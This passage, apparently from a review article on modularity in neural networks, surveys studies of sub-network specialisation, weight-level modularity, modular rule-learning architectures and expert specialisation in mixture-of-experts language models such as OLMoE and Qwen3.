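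Specialisation also changed while a network was running. It dropped as soon as densely linked sub-networks began to communicate, and it kept falling when the pictures were noisy. If only one digit was visible at first, both sub-networks specialised in that digit until the second appeared. A test at a single time step can therefore give the wrong impression of what a sub-network does.

Even the ideal solution to this task can fail the product test of Besserve and colleagues. Suppose each sub-network stores its own digit and the one bit it has received. The first might store "3, and the other digit is even", and the second might store "5, and the other digit is odd". Each state is possible on its own, but the two can't occur together, because 5 is not even. Sub-networks that remember the messages they exchange can't vary fully independently, however well they divide the work.

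*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* studies a recurrent network with two predefined groups of neurons, trained to remember two independent things. Each group specialised in one of them only when training also minimised the mutual information between the groups.

### Separate machinery in ordinary networks

Separate inputs and outputs can lead a network to develop separate parts even when none are built in. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such parts in ordinary trained networks. They trained an on–off switch for every weight, and the switches that stayed on for a sub-task marked the weights it needed. The OpenAI team later trained switches to isolate circuits in its sparse models, but used one for every neuron. Csordás and colleagues chose weights because two sub-tasks can use the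 same neuron but different weights.

They tested whether networks use different weights for different jobs and reuse the same weights when they do the same job twice, both of which are desirable. The networks did use different weights for different jobs to some degree. For example, one network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations shared fewer weights in its hidden layers than in its first and last layers.

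The second property was mostly missing. In another task, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. Csordás and colleagues then deleted all the weights that the first sum needed. An LSTM's accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second, and deleting the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. An ordinary feedforward network gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

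This is a clear double dissociation, but the network has learned addition twice, just as Howe and Wingate's language models seem to have stored the same knowledge more than once. Whether the networks shared weights depended more on where the numbers were input and output than on whether the computation was the same.

Duplication also appeared in a language task. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice", in all kinds of combinations, into a series of moves. Then they trained the switches on a subset of commands in which "jump" never appeared with other words. This removed almost half of an LSTM's output weights for the jump move, and the remaining network did badly on combinations it had previously handled. They conclude that the full network relied partly on weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

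Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty routing data. To add c and d with the same weights it uses to add a and b, a network would have to carry c and d to the same place in the same form. But the weights that carry numbers from layer to layer also transform them, and the researchers found that networks rarely learn to carry numbers without transforming them.

### One module for each rule

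In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested architectures with built-in routing on tasks made of several rules. In the simplest tasks, the network receives two numbers and a label that specifies the rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers. The researchers gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, so ideally every rule would have its own module.

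They compared an undivided network with three modular designs. In the standard design, every module computes an answer and a confidence score, and the output is an average of the answers weighted by confidence. In the second, the weights depend only on the rule's label, so the two numbers can't affect them. In the third, they assigned one module to each rule by hand. They trained about 20,000 networks, including recurrent and attention-based versions, on tasks with 2 to 32 rules.

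The networks with assigned modules usually did best, especially when there were many rules. With only a few rules, undivided networks often did about as well or better. The standard modular networks outperformed the undivided ones, but mostly by a little.

Mittal and colleagues found two faults in the modules that training had to organise by itself. One was collapse, in which some modules did little or nothing. If R is the number of modules, one of the measures of collapse is

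1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module).

With four modules, the measure of collapse is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if one is never active. The other fault was poor specialisation. A network that picks modules at random has neither collapse nor specialisation, so the researchers also measured how far the actual division of rules among modules was from a one-to-one assignment. Both faults worsened as the number of rules grew. Making the choice of module depend on the label alone helped only slightly.

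Gradient descent usually didn't find the ideal solution of one module for each rule, although the modular architecture could represent it and the input specified which rule applied. Mittal and colleagues suggest changes to the architecture and extra terms in the objective, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly.

Damirchi, Agostinelli and Jamshidi (2023) found in *Independent Modular Networks* that preset roles can help modules specialize. Using the 3D Shapes dataset, they trained a network with five modules that never received the image, so each could only store something fixed, and five that received the image and could modify what was stored. A penalty discouraged modules from encoding the same information. Without any labels, the fixed modules came to store shapes, but the network used the same module for all the cylinders, 40% of the capsules and 28% of the cubes. Training with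 shape labels made the division much cleaner, and the network then used a separate module for each shape in 78% to 100% of cases.

### Experts in language models

Many large language models now have a modular architecture. In each layer of a transformer, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the small subnetwork that processes each position separately with many such subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The output is

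y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it doesn't pick. OLMoE, for example, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for a given token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

No weights connect the experts within a layer, so they are completely separate in structure, but they all add their outputs to the same residual stream. Designers adopted experts mostly for efficiency, because they let a model have many weights but use only a few for each token. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, training typically optimises the routing to spread the work evenly, not to give each expert a meaning.

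Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the most favourable account of specialisation. They had a language model describe what each expert does, based on the 20 passages that activated the expert most strongly. A separate run of the same model then used the description to tell passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. For most of the hundreds of experts tested, the descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' roles were often narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and one in Qwen3 deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

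Herbst and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from small numbers of neurons. A single neuron was often enough in an expert, while ordinary models usually needed several. The advantage was greater in models that used a smaller share of their experts. However, the researchers made two choices that favour the experts. They reported the best expert in the best layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models far more candidates, and they tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it.

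Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 experts in OLMoE on sentences written to match each expert's description. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected next word. OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The control is more informative, because the router did not select these experts in 80% of the sentences written for other experts. But the researchers calculated each expert's contribution without removing the expert, so the test doesn't show what the model would do without it.

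Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by examining how three models routed exam questions in nine subject areas, including mathematics, law and biology. For each area, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weights. They then compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so two subjects typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. They call this shared core a "standing committee", and found it even in a model with two extra experts that are always active, which designers include to handle the common work.

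Part of this overlap may come from the test. Wang and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions may end similarly whatever the subject. Their examples suggest that the shared experts handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle subject knowledge. If so, averaging the routing weights would make the specialized experts hard to detect.

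Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers look inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, score each neuron by the size of its contribution to the output,

√(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖,

where p is the weight of the neuron's expert for a token, a is the neuron's activation, w is its list of outgoing weights and the sum runs over all the tokens. They calculated the scores for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code in six models, then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

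Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. The agreement within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the samples agreed only on which experts to use. Multiple-choice and free-form texts from the same domain shared only 35% of their top neurons, which supports the suspicion that format contributed to the overlap Wang and colleagues found.

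Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were important for only one domain. For a typical domain, the experts with more than their share of these neurons made up 13–23% of all experts and contained 66–83% of such neurons. The router sent these experts more text from that domain than from others, but most of them also contained neurons for other domains, so an expert can receive more text from one domain without being a module for it.

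The boundaries between experts are also a poor guide to which parts of a model can be removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the least important quarter of the neurons, regardless of which experts they were in, six models kept 91–98% of their performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, this gave an average score 2.9 percentage points higher than an established method that removes whole experts. The methods also measure importance differently, so ignoring expert boundaries may not explain the entire gap.

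A researcher could test whether an expert is a module for a domain by removing it and comparing the damage in that domain with the damage elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues report that removing a domain's top neurons does harm, which indicates that models rely on them. Their results suggest that removing an expert would do the most damage in the domain where the expert is used most, but would also affect other domains. The damage might also be hard to interpret, because the router could send the same tokens to another expert that partly compensates.

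A specialised expert may still be of little use alone. During training, OLMoE always adds up the outputs of eight experts, so each one learns to contribute to a sum. The competing groups in Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifiers worked best the way they had been trained, whether alone or together. If language models behave the same way, designers who want experts to work both alone and together will have to train them both ways.
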